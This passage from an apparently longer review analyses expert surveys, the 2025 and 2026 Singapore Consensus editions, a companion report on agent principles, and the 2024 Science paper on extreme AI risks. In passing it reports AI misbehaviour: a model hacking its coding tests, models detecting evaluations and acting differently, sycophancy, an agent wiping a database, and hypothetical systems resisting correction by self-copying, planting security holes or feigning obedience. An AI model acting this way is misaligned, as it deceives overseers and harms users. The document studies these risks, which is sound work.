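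All 76 respondents rated all four risks, but only 12 worked on CBRN threats, so most of the answers on those threats came from people who specialise in something else. The published descriptions also appear to contain a copying error. "Sharing safety cases" and "transparent governance structures" have the same description, about disclosing to a regulator how a company makes high-stakes decisions, whereas a safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. The two measures got almost the same ratings for three of the four risks, as one would expect if respondents saw the same faulty description, in which case the survey did not measure their views on safety cases.

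The assumption of ideal enforcement is defensible because it separates the value of a measure from the competence of whoever runs it. But many of the respondents' written doubts were about how the measures would be carried out. Respondents noted that auditors lack standard methods and may not be independent, and that a company assessing its own model has an interest in releasing it. The percentages are probably best read as how useful each measure could be if everyone involved carried it out properly.

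### Thresholds for advanced AI systems

Uuk and colleagues' list of eight included intolerable risk thresholds, but they did not ask where to set those thresholds. The Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries) and Oxford researchers took up that question in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025). They put 98 statements to experts in September and October 2024, and 166 of the 379 people invited took part. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, so the sample included many more officials than the earlier surveys did. About a quarter of the respondents who gave their sector worked in the public sector.

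A threshold here is a predefined point above which a company has to do more to reduce risk. The survey distinguished four types, and respondents rated whether each should exist on the same scale from -2 to 2 as in 2023:

- A risk threshold is a level of probability and severity of harm (mean agreement 1.07).
- A capability threshold combines something a model can do with the safeguards that would be adequate for it (1.13).
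- A red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards (1.01).
- A training compute threshold is an amount of computation used to train a model (0.28).

Respondents agreed most strongly on the general qualities of a good threshold. They agreed that outsiders should be able to verify whether a model has exceeded a threshold (1.56), that authorities should be able to enforce it (1.46), and that it should rest on explicit arguments (1.42). They also agreed that conflicts of interest can influence the people who set thresholds (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44).

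They rejected companies alone setting thresholds (-1.43) and, more mildly, governments alone doing so (-0.42). The statement that the two should set thresholds together scored close to zero (-0.03). They favoured panels that include academics, civil society and the people affected alongside companies and governments (1.08). No statement covered how such a panel would decide if its members disagreed, which would be its main difficulty.

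### Where agreement on thresholds broke down

Respondents usually agreed less with statements that specified a method, a number or a consequence. The table pairs some general statements with more specific ones from the same survey.

| General statement | Mean | More specific statement | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 | Risk thresholds should be based on cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
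| There should be a threshold above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 | There should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.50 |
| Accredited third parties should verify whether a system exceeds thresholds | 1.28 | Accredited or unaccredited third parties should verify this | 0.46 |
| Capability thresholds should show when a system needs more safeguards | 1.21 | Capability thresholds should determine whether to pause development | 0.50 |

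Respondents were sure that a risk threshold needs a justification, but they gave no particular kind more than lukewarm support. No other method was more popular than cost-benefit analysis. Expert opinion scored 0.63 as a basis for thresholds, limits from other industries scored 0.61, and the risks that people accept in everyday life, such as when driving, scored -0.02. Respondents also agreed that limits from other industries might not apply to AI (0.82), so some of them must have endorsed that method while doubting that it would work.

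The 2023 statement on third-party audits, which had 98% support, did not specify who qualifies as an auditor. In the third row, adding the words "unaccredited or" cut the score by almost two-thirds, so many respondents evidently would not have accepted an audit by just any outside firm a company hired.

Respondents were similarly cautious about pausing. They agreed that a company should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), but were neutral (0.00) on whether current methods of estimating risk are too unreliable for a strict rule, such as a ban on deploying any system above the threshold. They were more willing to pause development when a model crosses a red line (1.27), though the survey had already defined a red line as an unacceptable capability.

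Capability thresholds may have the deepest problem. The survey's definition requires them to specify adequate safeguards, but respondents agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards would be adequate for which capabilities. They agreed with this as strongly as they supported having the thresholds (mean 1.13). Experts can support thresholds before anyone knows how to set them, but a government that takes that support as permission to write them into law will find that the experts don't know which safeguards to specify.

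The most disputed statement was that some thresholds should be defined in terms of training compute. The AI Act already uses such a threshold, 10²⁵ operations, to identify models with systemic risk. The advantage of compute is that anyone with access to the records can measure it, even before a model exists. The objection is that it is only a rough measure of danger, particularly as more efficient methods let developers build capable models with less of it. In a public consultation alongside the survey, 25 of the 45 participants made some version of this objection, and 26 said that compute thresholds should only complement other types. The experts similarly agreed that compute alone should not decide whether a system's risk is unacceptable (1.20), and some saw a use for it in selecting systems for closer examination (0.68).

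Even on compute thresholds, respondents were not sharply polarized. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely answers vary, was 0.97, compared with 1.41 if responses had been spread evenly across the five possible answers. Many respondents probably had only a mild opinion, and more than a tenth answered "I don't know" to some statements about the number of compute thresholds.

### Companies and everyone else

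Private-sector respondents disagreed slightly with using compute thresholds to pick out systems for closer examination (-0.17), while other respondents agreed (0.79). Private-sector respondents also disagreed with separate thresholds for open-weight models, which the others supported (-0.42 against 0.52). Both groups supported telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold, the private sector less strongly (0.50 against 1.33).

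Schuett and colleagues don't report how many people these averages cover. Allowing for rounding, the private-sector averages are all multiples of 1/12 and the others are multiples of 1/33, so the comparison is probably between 12 people in the private sector and 33 others. Assuming the researchers used the usual 95% intervals, the two largest gaps are about three and a half times their standard error, so chance is a less convincing explanation for them than for the 2023 differences between lab staff and others.

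The difference also runs in the same direction as in 2023, when lab staff were less keen than others on notifying the state before a release. Here, people from the private sector were less keen on notifying a public body. The two groups are not the same, because the second includes consultants and staff of ordinary technology firms. Still, both samples suggest that people who would have to report to the authorities are less supportive of doing so, and this difference seems more likely than not to be real.

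Schuett and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limitation of the survey. They never asked whether thresholds are a good way to govern AI, and their 98 questions about thresholds may have implied that they are. Some respondents expressed doubt about this in their comments. The number of respondents fell from about 160 for the first group of statements to about 113 for the last, and those who rejected the premise had the most reason to stop early. The averages for the later questions may therefore overstate support among everyone who started the survey.

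### Research priorities under a fixed budget

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, applied the survey method to research instead of company practices. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. For each area, they asked whether solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage), and whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. They called these measures importance and tractability, scored each from 1 to 5, and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score out of 25.

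This question is much more specific than whether a topic deserves more study. It specifies a harm, a budget and a deadline, so a funder can compare the answers directly with a grant proposal. The five highest-ranked areas were these, with the number of raters for each in brackets.

| Research area | Promise | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergence and scaling patterns on particular tasks | 21.25 | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) |
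| Evaluations of CBRN capabilities | 20.22 | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) |
| Evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 20.19 | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) |
| Monitoring and oversight of AI agents | 19.70 | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) |
| Evaluations of cyber capabilities | 19.13 | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) |

The first area is predicting which abilities appear as models grow. Three of the others are ways of testing for dangerous capabilities, which was already among the most popular practices in 2023.

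Asking about importance and tractability separately was useful because eight areas scored high on importance but low on tractability. Some involved security engineering, such as controlling access to a model or protecting its supply chain, and the others involved trying to understand what happens inside a model. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that these areas probably need larger programmes lasting several years. A survey with one question about priority would have ranked them either near the top, where a small funder might waste money on them, or in the middle, where a large funder might overlook them.

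The ranking is fragile. About one in ten of the 515 researchers invited took part, and they rated only areas in which they had expertise, about five each. The average area therefore got between two and three ratings per question. O'Brien and colleagues excluded areas with two or fewer ratings but kept those with three. If one of the three people who rated the importance of emergence had chosen "neutral" instead of "strongly agree", its promise score would have fallen to 18.4 and it would have ranked fifth at best. O'Brien and colleagues call the results directional because of the small sample, yet they cite "strong expert consensus" in their recommendations to funders.

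The choice of respondents may also have biased the scores, and a larger sample would not fix this. The researchers mainly invited people who had written important papers in each area. These people know the most about what $10 million could achieve, but they are also the most likely to receive it, and they presumably chose their field because they thought it important. Since each area had different raters, a high score may partly reflect how enthusiastic its specialists are. Of the 53 respondents, 52 identified at least one area as both important and tractable, but this is weak evidence of good opportunities because researchers can be expected to say that something in their own field is worth funding. Having some respondents rate areas outside their own would show how much this affects the scores.

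### General and specific questions

Much of the evidence suggests that experts agree on general practices and disagree on specifics, but some of it points the other way. Three items in the thresholds survey concerned whether a company should notify the government. Mean agreement was 0.65 if a model exceeds a compute threshold, 1.04 if it exceeds a capability threshold and 1.26 if it crosses a red line. In 2023, notifying a state actor before deployment had scored 0.90, with the only condition being that the model was powerful. A specific trigger can therefore raise agreement if it gives a good reason for the duty. Support fell when the added detail left the purpose of the duty in doubt, as with compute thresholds, or committed a company to stopping.

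These comparisons are most reliable for the three notification statements, because the same people answered both versions. Comparisons between surveys are less reliable because both the samples and the wording changed. None of these surveys randomly split its sample and gave each half a different version of the same item, such as an audit with no mention of delay and an audit that delays a release by two months. This would take little extra work and would show how much of the agreement depends on leaving out the drawbacks.

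The surveys are also less independent than their number suggests. Jonas Schuett led the 2023 survey and the one on thresholds, and Noemi Dreksler co-wrote the 2023 survey and the one on effectiveness. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) presents another survey, which the Future of Life Institute supported. Researchers who know each other's work tend to reuse its items. Uuk and colleagues cite the 2023 survey as a source for many of their measures, so audits and risk assessments came out on top again partly because they were on the list. The IAPS survey also drew on the 2023 method, though its items came mostly from technical literature.

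Asking experts whether a measure is effective doesn't establish how much it would achieve. They can, without contradiction, call it effective and still expect the remaining danger to be far too high. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged 24 risks under two scenarios, one in which companies and governments carry on as they are and one in which they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The experts expected such efforts to make the harms less severe, but they still put the likelihood of catastrophic harm above 5% for all 24 risks. For several, including dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and the concentration of power, they put it above 10%. The scenario bundles many measures together, so these estimates don't measure the effect of audits or incident reports in particular.

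## The Singapore Consensus of 2025 and 2026

The two editions of the Singapore Consensus, produced at conferences in Singapore in April 2025 and May 2026, are long lists of research problems on which the drafters found broad agreement among participants from China, the United States, Europe and elsewhere. The scientists, company staff and officials who attended could ask for changes to the items, whereas survey respondents can only rate the items they are given. Neither edition gives figures for the agreement, so readers have to judge its strength from the procedure and the text.

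### From existing agendas to a shared text

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) draws mainly on the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired and 33 governments backed. The report covers what the models can do, what could go wrong and how well safeguards work, but it endorses no policy. The Singapore drafters turned its account of open problems into a research agenda. They also name 13 other sources, including agendas from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the British government's AI institute. One of the 13 is the *Science* paper with 25 authors, so the Singapore list may have taken any items they share from that paper.

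A committee of eight senior academics prepared a consultation draft and sent it to everyone attending the conference. Over 100 participants from 11 countries met on 26 April 2025, and the committee revised the text several times in response to written and spoken comments. On 8 May, Singapore's AI Safety Institute announced *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, calling it "a living document" that was still open to researchers' views. The announcement came only 12 days after the conference, so the committee had probably settled most of the content beforehand.

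For the second edition, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the first text and followed the same steps. Over 100 participants from 13 countries met on 18 and 19 May 2026. The committee kept all eight original members and added six, including Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, and Lee Wan Sie of the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singaporean government agency whose staff helped write both editions. Several committee members have also signed other lists.

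The participants seem to have been more international than the respondents to the 2023 survey. In 2025 they included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, as well as researchers from Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. People from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei joined in 2026. Neither edition explains how the organisers chose whom to invite. Song and colleagues note that contributors gave their own views, not necessarily those of their employers, so the participation of two OpenAI researchers, for example, does not mean that OpenAI endorsed the list.

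### Consensus without a vote

Neither edition publishes votes, a ranking of topics or the names of people who disagreed. The Singapore drafters say they designed the text to bring together "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", but they announced no threshold for consensus, whereas the Asilomar organisers announced one of 90%. Readers can therefore tell that the drafters kept a topic after the comments, but not how many participants supported it.

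Bengio and colleagues conclude that the 2026 contributors showed a high level of agreement on priorities, but concede that not all of them agree on how to prioritise the research. Both can be true if a "priority" is a topic that deserves more work, rather than one that deserves it first. The organisers had wanted more than that, since their page for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* calls for research areas that are both "broadly agreed to be valuable" and prioritised, to make research more effective.

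The 2026 edition comes closer to setting priorities. It has a note that sorts the research into seven policy areas, such as cyber misuse and child safety, and identifies the directions that experts consider most urgent. However, the note covers so much of the main list that a funder with $10 million would still not know what to fund first. O'Brien and colleagues' survey gave funders a ranking, although some of its scores came from only three people.

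The first edition openly reports disagreement about loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. Song and colleagues quote the International AI Safety Report's finding that some experts consider this implausible in the next several years, others consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. They conclude that the field needs better ways to assess the risk. People on all sides can accept that conclusion without settling their dispute about the danger, because a sceptic may expect the research to show that it is small.

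The 2026 edition no longer contains that passage, but it does contain several alarming forecasts, including that a major biological attack carried out with AI's help "may be possible within months or years". The drafters also report that scientists broadly expect hacking abilities like those of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, to spread and cause disruption within months. Without votes, readers can't tell whether a hundred people share these expectations or mainly the drafters do. A participant who wanted more research on biological misuse could have accepted the document without believing the forecast. It seems safest to treat the research topics as the consensus and the surrounding claims as the drafters' argument for them.

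Deletions are just as hard to interpret. The second edition dropped the first edition's separate entries on off-switches, on the science of measuring AI risks, and on ways to stop others from copying a model's abilities by training a second model on its answers. The drafters may have cut these entries because participants objected to them, to make room for newer problems, or to shorten the text. Explaining each major change would be easy and would tell readers much more about what the participants agreed on.

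### Assessing risk

Both editions follow the principle of defence in depth, which means using several layers of protection because any single one may fail. The first edition covers three areas: assessing risks, developing safer systems, and controlling systems once they are in use.

Much of the research on risk assessment is about making tests more informative. One priority is the uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a harmful task by comparing people who have access to it with people who don't. The result is closer to what a government needs to know than an exam score is, because a model may answer biology questions well without giving a novice much practical help.

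Another research priority, which would support third-party audits, is secure infrastructure for outside evaluators. Ideally, evaluators could test a model thoroughly without being able to take its parameters, which would protect the developer's property. The developer also would not learn exactly which tests they ran, making it harder to prepare the model for them. Song and colleagues say that such infrastructure is known to be possible. The remaining work is to build it and decide how much access each kind of evaluation needs.

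A third priority is to forecast harms that have not happened yet. Developers could use methods from nuclear safety and aviation, such as mapping the chains of events that lead to an accident. The Singapore Consensus takes the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the International AI Safety Report, in which a government that acts early may adopt measures that prove useless, while one that waits for proof may act too late. Better forecasting would ease the dilemma but wouldn't remove it.

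### Building safer systems

The section on development takes its order from safety engineering, in which engineers specify how a system should behave, build it, and then verify that it behaves that way.

Specification is difficult because a system may satisfy the wording of its goal but not the intention. A chatbot trained to give answers that users approve of may end up flattering them. In one documented case, a model looked for weaknesses in how its programming work was scored, wrote "let's hack", and found solutions that passed the tests without solving the problems. Specification is also difficult because human preferences change over time and conflict with each other.

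One priority in development is to avoid giving a system dangerous abilities that its task doesn't require. The Singapore Consensus distinguishes between autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that systems with all three are the hardest to control. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is highly intelligent in one narrow field but has little autonomy or generality. A robotic lawnmower has only autonomy. Researchers could therefore make a system safer by limiting any one of the three. The scheme is useful but doesn't cover every danger, since a narrow tool for designing toxins would be easy to control but still very harmful if misused.

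Resistance to attack is another priority at this stage. Users can often get around a model's safeguards with carefully written requests. The 2026 edition cites a public competition in which participants carried out over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 commercial systems. It adds that developers have made such attacks much more laborious, though no system is secure.

The most ambitious idea for verification is to give quantitative guarantees, like those engineers can give for jet engines. Some researchers hope to prove mathematically that parts of a system meet their specifications. Others try to understand what happens inside a model. Both editions say that current methods cannot give strong assurances about the most capable models. The participants evidently agreed that these approaches deserve support, which is a much weaker claim than saying they will work.

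### Control after release

Control research covers monitoring a system in use and intervening when it misbehaves. Some of the methods are ordinary, such as filtering a chatbot's answers, watching for customers who try to misuse it, and keeping records that help investigators after an incident.

A harder problem is supervising AI systems that are more capable than people and might resist supervision. One line of research uses weaker but more trustworthy AI systems to help people check the work of stronger ones. Another would use an AI system with no goals of its own to assess an agent's proposed actions and block unsafe ones. An agent is an AI system that plans and acts with little human oversight, for example by editing files or using websites.

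The second edition warns that this research, on methods for supervising very capable systems, could also help companies build systems that people can't reliably monitor. Bengio and colleagues therefore caution against presenting such work as safety research when it brings no net benefit for safety. They also point out that developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, although nobody has verified that the overseers are trustworthy. The first edition had no such warning in this passage. The addition reads like the drafters' answer to an objection. If so, it shows that participants at a conference can keep an item on the list but attach a condition to it, which they can't do in a survey.

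### Societal resilience and the growth of misuse

In 2025, societal resilience was a single paragraph at the end of the control section. The 2026 Consensus made it a fourth area, on the grounds that growing misuse and malfunctions showed that prevention alone was not enough. It moved several topics there from the control section, such as tracing the origin of AI-generated images and tracking who uses large amounts of computing power.

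Other parts go further than the first edition. One priority is to measure how much developers use their own models internally to build new models and check their safety. Outsiders know little about this, and the drafters say even basic measures don't exist yet. They also want defenders to benefit from AI before attackers do, for example by finding and repairing software flaws faster. The same area includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, which would make biological attacks harder whichever model an attacker used, and shared incident reporting, which scored well in Uuk and colleagues' survey.

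The drafters had many reasons to emphasise misuse. They cite an estimate that realistic AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse increased by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. An increase that large usually means the starting number was tiny, so a UNICEF figure gives a better idea of the scale. In 11 countries, 1.2 million children said that someone had turned images of them into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

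Open-weight models are the second emphasis of the 2026 edition. On common benchmarks, they are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can filter requests and ban users, but anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. The drafters therefore want protections that survive modification. Removing dangerous material from the data before training looks most promising. In one study, a model trained without text related to biological threats was more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as models protected by methods applied after training.

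Unlearning methods, which try to make a finished model forget, have done worse. The 2025 Singapore Consensus said that a few dozen steps of further training could often undo protections against tampering. By 2026, the best methods withstood several hundred steps. The two figures come from different studies, and several hundred steps is still little work for a determined person. This supports the respondents in Uuk and colleagues' survey who doubted that unlearning would reduce risks. It also explains why the 2026 edition pairs open-weight safety with resilience, since a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

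The third emphasis matters most for the practices that experts rated highest in 2023. Some models can now recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found so much of this in a version of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends). A company could pass an audit and publish the result in good faith, and the public would still not know how the model behaves outside the test. The Consensus recommends making tests more like real use and giving outsiders secure access so that they can detect the problem. It leaves open how well this will work with future models.

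Even when a model doesn't recognise that it is being tested, the tests may not check for the right problems. In April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations did not detect that a new version of GPT-4o was excessively flattering, to the point of affirming some users' unhealthy behaviour.

### Areas of mutual interest

Companies and countries that compete over AI have reasons to keep their research secret. The Singapore Consensus argues that some safety work is an exception. It calls this work an area of mutual interest, meaning that rivals can share it without losing much competitive advantage. Boeing and Airbus, for example, compete for orders but cooperate on safety information and standards. The Consensus sees AI developers as being in a similar position, because a serious incident anywhere could turn the public against AI worldwide.

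They apply the term to topics throughout the list. Filters that remove child abuse material and weapons instructions from training data are a good example, since they are easy to share and no developer gains from keeping such content. The list also includes thresholds for unacceptable risk, incident reports and common standards for agents. On tests of dangerous capabilities, Song and colleagues say that a country may want to warn others that a new model could help criminals everywhere, but that a method for bringing out more dangerous abilities could itself be too sensitive to share.

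The argument is more convincing for some harms than for others. Both editions claim that no organisation or country benefits when AI incidents occur. Yet a developer may win customers when a rival's product fails, and a government that uses software flaws to spy on others may not want everyone to learn how to find and repair them. Mutual interest is probably strongest for child abuse material and pandemic weapons and weakest for hacking. The comparison with aircraft also leaves out that governments investigate serious air accidents, so manufacturers don't share information purely out of self-interest. Much of the incident sharing in AI, by contrast, is still a proposal.

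Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features built into chips that could show who is running what, where and on how much hardware. The 2025 edition said they could also block or halt computations that failed a check. The 2026 entry leaves this out and stresses privacy. It says that users could choose what to disclose, and it presents the technology as a way to verify international agreements without exposing company secrets. Neither edition explains the change, but it makes a sensitive topic easier to agree on by dropping the use that a country dependent on foreign chips would be most likely to oppose.

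### Why a technical list is easier to agree on

Both editions exclude research on AI policy, which probably made it much easier for Chinese and Western participants to agree. A scientist in Beijing and one in California can both want a better test for biological misuse while disagreeing about American limits on chip exports, whether governments should restrict open-weight models, and which authority should see the test results. The list does not require them to settle these disagreements. On open-weight models, for example, the drafters describe benefits and risks, including the danger that closed models concentrate power, and recommend research into safeguards. Officials could attend without committing their governments to a regulation. Some participants may also have found it easier to agree because they knew each other from other dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists.

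The 2026 drafters seem to have found the restriction uncomfortable. They write in their conclusion that technical solutions "will be far from sufficient" without robust policies, that a race between great powers is in no population's interest, and that policymakers should make developers more transparent. These are the most political statements in the document and among the least specific, since the drafters don't say which laws countries should pass.

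A research list is also of limited use where research is not the main obstacle. The drafters say that the science of child safety is comparatively mature and that the problem is getting companies to adopt common standards and safeguards. They say much the same about some of the past year's prominent incidents, which researchers had predicted and known how to prevent for years.

### Use by governments and funders

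*Strengthening global AI safety*, a commentary published on the OECD's AI policy website, recommends the 2025 list to governments and developers. It presents the list as a research roadmap that gives practical content to the OECD's AI principles, and says the list can help keep local systems in line with international best practice. The commentary is not evidence that any government has used the list this way.

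The second edition describes how AI and its risks changed in a year, but not whether anyone funded a project because the 2025 list recommended it. Such influence would be hard to prove anyway, because the first edition drew on the research agendas of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. If one of these companies now pays for work on the list, it may only be carrying out its earlier plans. Better evidence would be a funder citing the list when it moved money into a topic it had neglected.

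The drafters acknowledge that contributors from only some parts of the world wrote the text, in English, and that few of the estimated 6.8 billion people who don't use generative AI have any say in the discussion. Blue and Hogan made a similar complaint about Asilomar. These limits are less damaging to a list of technical problems than to a set of principles about how humanity should use AI, but they matter more in the passages on society, such as those about which rules and institutions should govern AI agents.

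### The companion report on AI agents

The 2026 edition comes with a second report, on managing the risks of agents. Its writers also asked conference participants for comments, but they looked for agreement in research papers, company documents, technical standards, laws and government guidance. They treated it as a sign of convergence when several organisations had independently adopted or recommended the same practice. This led them to ten principles.

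| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Least privilege | An agent has only the access that its current task needs |
| Traceable identity | Others can verify which agent acted, and on whose behalf |
| Auditability | Authorised people can reconstruct what the agent did |
| Validated deployment | Tests and release criteria fit the agent's autonomy and setting |
| Adversarial resilience | The agent can withstand, detect and recover from attacks |
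| Multi-agent stability | Errors don't spread or build up when agents interact |
| Runtime assurance | The agent in use still behaves like the one that passed the tests |
| Interruptibility | People can pause, redirect, stop and reverse the agent's actions |
| Legibility | People can understand how the agent reached its decisions |
| Human oversight | People decide at set points, depending on how risky an action is |

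Least privilege is one of the principles with the clearest support. An agent that sorts a folder of invoices doesn't need to read its owner's email, and if it has no access, an attacker who takes over the agent can't read the email either. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works in an isolated environment, with network access off by default and changes limited to the current project's files. Huawei Cloud advises users of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, not to save time by granting permissions "with a single click". Government bodies in Singapore and China have published similar advice. The Singapore Consensus nonetheless notes that least privilege is not yet an enforceable rule.

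Interruptibility is hard to achieve. The agent must not be able to interfere with the stop button, so Huawei's rules for its HarmonyOS operating system forbid agents from disabling the "back" key or the function that ends a program. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework proposes that operators first slow an agent down, then cut it off from sensitive resources, and shut it down completely only in critical cases. But stopping an agent doesn't repair damage it has already done, as when an AI coding agent wiped a software company's database in July 2025. Google Cloud suggests grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo them together, which works for files but hardly for a payment or a published message.

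Companies agree on the aim of human oversight but are still learning how to achieve it. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks for confirmation before actions with real consequences, requires the user to watch while it works on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks. But people who see many confirmation requests start to approve them without reading, a problem that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity both described in their responses to the American standards agency. Anthropic also found that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt the agent more often. Perhaps they have learned when to pay attention, though the finding doesn't show whether they interrupt at the right moments.

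Reading documents has an advantage over asking for opinions, because customers and regulators can hold a company to a security rule it has published but not to an anonymous survey answer. It also lets readers compare Chinese and American companies. But the documents are mostly the companies' own accounts, and a published rule doesn't prove that a product follows it. The writers also searched for examples of each principle, which makes companies that wrote the principle down easier to find than companies that ignore it. The main report is less encouraging and says that the field of AI agents generally lacks transparency and standard safety practices.

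The documents cited in support of the principles are less independent of the report than they appear. IMDA, which helped organise the conference, also wrote a governance framework for agents that the report cites for six of the ten principles. A risk management framework by the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI is cited for three. The heads of both organisations sat on the steering committee, and a Concordia employee was one of the lead writers. Each principle also has support from sources other than these two frameworks. The legal sources vary in weight too. They include binding articles of the EU's AI Act that apply only to high-risk systems, Chinese and Singaporean guidance, draft standards, and an American request for information, which imposes no obligations.

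The companion report calls its results exploratory and says that convergence on agents is "thinner" than in more established areas of AI risk. The most mature practices come from ordinary computer security, such as limiting access and keeping records. Multi-agent stability is among the least developed areas, because agents that are each safe alone can still cause harm together and no single company can test all the combinations. The ten principles cover only agents that are compromised, misused or malfunctioning. The companion report excludes agents that work as built but effectively pursue the wrong goals, even though the main report treats that kind of failure as a reason for urgent research.

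## Joint papers and statements by prominent scientists

Signatories of a joint paper or statement usually have less room to negotiate than participants at the Singapore conferences, who could object to one paragraph and perhaps get it changed. A small group writes the text, sends it to prominent scientists, makes some changes, and publishes it with the names of those who agreed to sign. Because signatories endorse the whole text, readers can't tell which recommendations they accepted only reluctantly. Readers usually can't tell how many people declined to sign either, whereas Schuett and colleagues at least reported how many of the people they invited didn't respond.

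Joint papers and statements have the advantage of public signatures, whereas the 2023 survey's ratings are anonymous. A journalist can ask the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton why he thinks governments should be ready to license AI development, and a poor answer could damage his reputation.

### The argument of the Science paper

The best-known example is *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published on 20 May 2024. Alphabet held $113.8 billion in cash and similar assets at the end of 2022. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put the whole process at more than $100 million. Bengio and colleagues infer from such figures that companies can afford training runs 100 to 1,000 times larger. They see no fundamental reason for progress to stop at human level, and want governments to take seriously the possibility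 that AI will outperform people in many critical fields within this decade or the next.

In their view, the danger grows as companies build systems that plan, act and pursue goals on their own. Nobody knows how to make such a system reliably respect complex human values, so even a careful developer might train one with unintended goals. A capable system could then resist correction, for instance by copying itself to other servers or planting security holes in the code it writes.

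People could also lose control of AI even if it doesn't resist them. A company whose rivals let AI make decisions without human checks may have to do the same or lose business, and armies and governments face similar pressure. Better training methods might prevent AI from resisting control but would do little about this competitive pressure, which is a good reason to combine research with regulation, as the paper does.

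The paper gives no probability for its timeframe, "this decade or the next," which runs to the end of the 2030s. Someone who expected such systems in 2027 could have signed it, and so could someone who gave them a 10% chance by 2039.

### What the 25 authors recommend

The paper divides its research priorities into two groups. The first needs breakthroughs to make AI reliably safe. It includes overseeing systems that can produce false but convincing answers, making them behave predictably in new situations, understanding how they reach decisions, and preparing for failures that researchers had mostly seen only in theory, such as a model that feigns obedience. The second group would help governments and the public cope if those efforts fall short. It covers tests for dangerous capabilities and for alignment, better risk assessment, and society's resilience to harm.

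The call for at least a third of AI research and development budgets covers this whole programme and ethical use. Bengio and colleagues describe that share as comparable to spending on capabilities, although a company that spent the other two-thirds on capabilities would be spending twice as much on them. They give no calculation to support a third over a quarter or a half. Spending a third would clearly be a large change. The University of Oxford's press release for the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, puts safety at only 1 to 3% of AI publications, though publications are a poor guide to company budgets because companies don't publish everything they do. Companies could also easily game the target by counting much of their ordinary work on product reliability as safety.

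The paper's first recommendation for governments is to set up expert institutions that can act fast, with far more money than current plans would give them. The press release compares the US AI Safety Institute's annual budget of $10 million with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The comparison shows that $10 million is very little for supervising an industry that could cause disasters, though it doesn't establish what an AI regulator should cost, because the FDA oversees food, medicines and medical devices for the whole country. The institutions would need to know what developers are doing, so the paper also recommends incident reporting, whistleblower protections, registration of important information about the most advanced models, and the early access for auditors described at the start of this reference.

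Because they doubt how much tests can prove, Bengio and colleagues also recommend that developers make a safety case, as manufacturers do in aviation. A company would have to show that its model's risks are acceptable before releasing it. If a regulator relies on tests alone, the company may release the model unless somebody finds a problem.

The safety case requirement may also be the most restrictive item in the paper. The paper's first version states that if developers built advanced autonomous AI today, nobody would know how to make it safe or how to test its safety properly. If that is still true when such systems arrive, no honest safety case could succeed, and the requirement would amount to a ban until research catches up. A regulator could avoid this by accepting weaker arguments, but then the safety case would offer less protection. The requirement's effect therefore depends more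 on how much certainty the regulator demands than on whether the law mentions safety cases, and the paper doesn't specify how much certainty is enough.

Finally, the paper recommends policies that take effect automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. For exceptionally capable systems, governments should be ready to license development, restrict what AI may do in important social roles, halt development and deployment, control access, and require security that can withstand state hackers. Until such laws exist, companies should publish "if-then" commitments, which specify the measures they will take if they find a particular dangerous capability.

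Conditional rules probably made agreement much easier. A scientist who doubts that AI will ever evade human control loses little by supporting restrictions that apply only to AI that can do so. Both the condition and the consequence are hard to write, because models may recognise when they are being tested and experts don't yet know which safeguards to require.

### How the text changed before publication

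Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) posted a first version, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, in October 2023, shortly before the first international summit on AI safety. The published version is longer, and its recommendations go further.

| Topic | October 2023 | May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Regulators get access to models before deployment | External auditors get on-site access from the start of development |
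| Proof of safety | Standards that depend on a model's capabilities | Developers must show that risks are acceptable |
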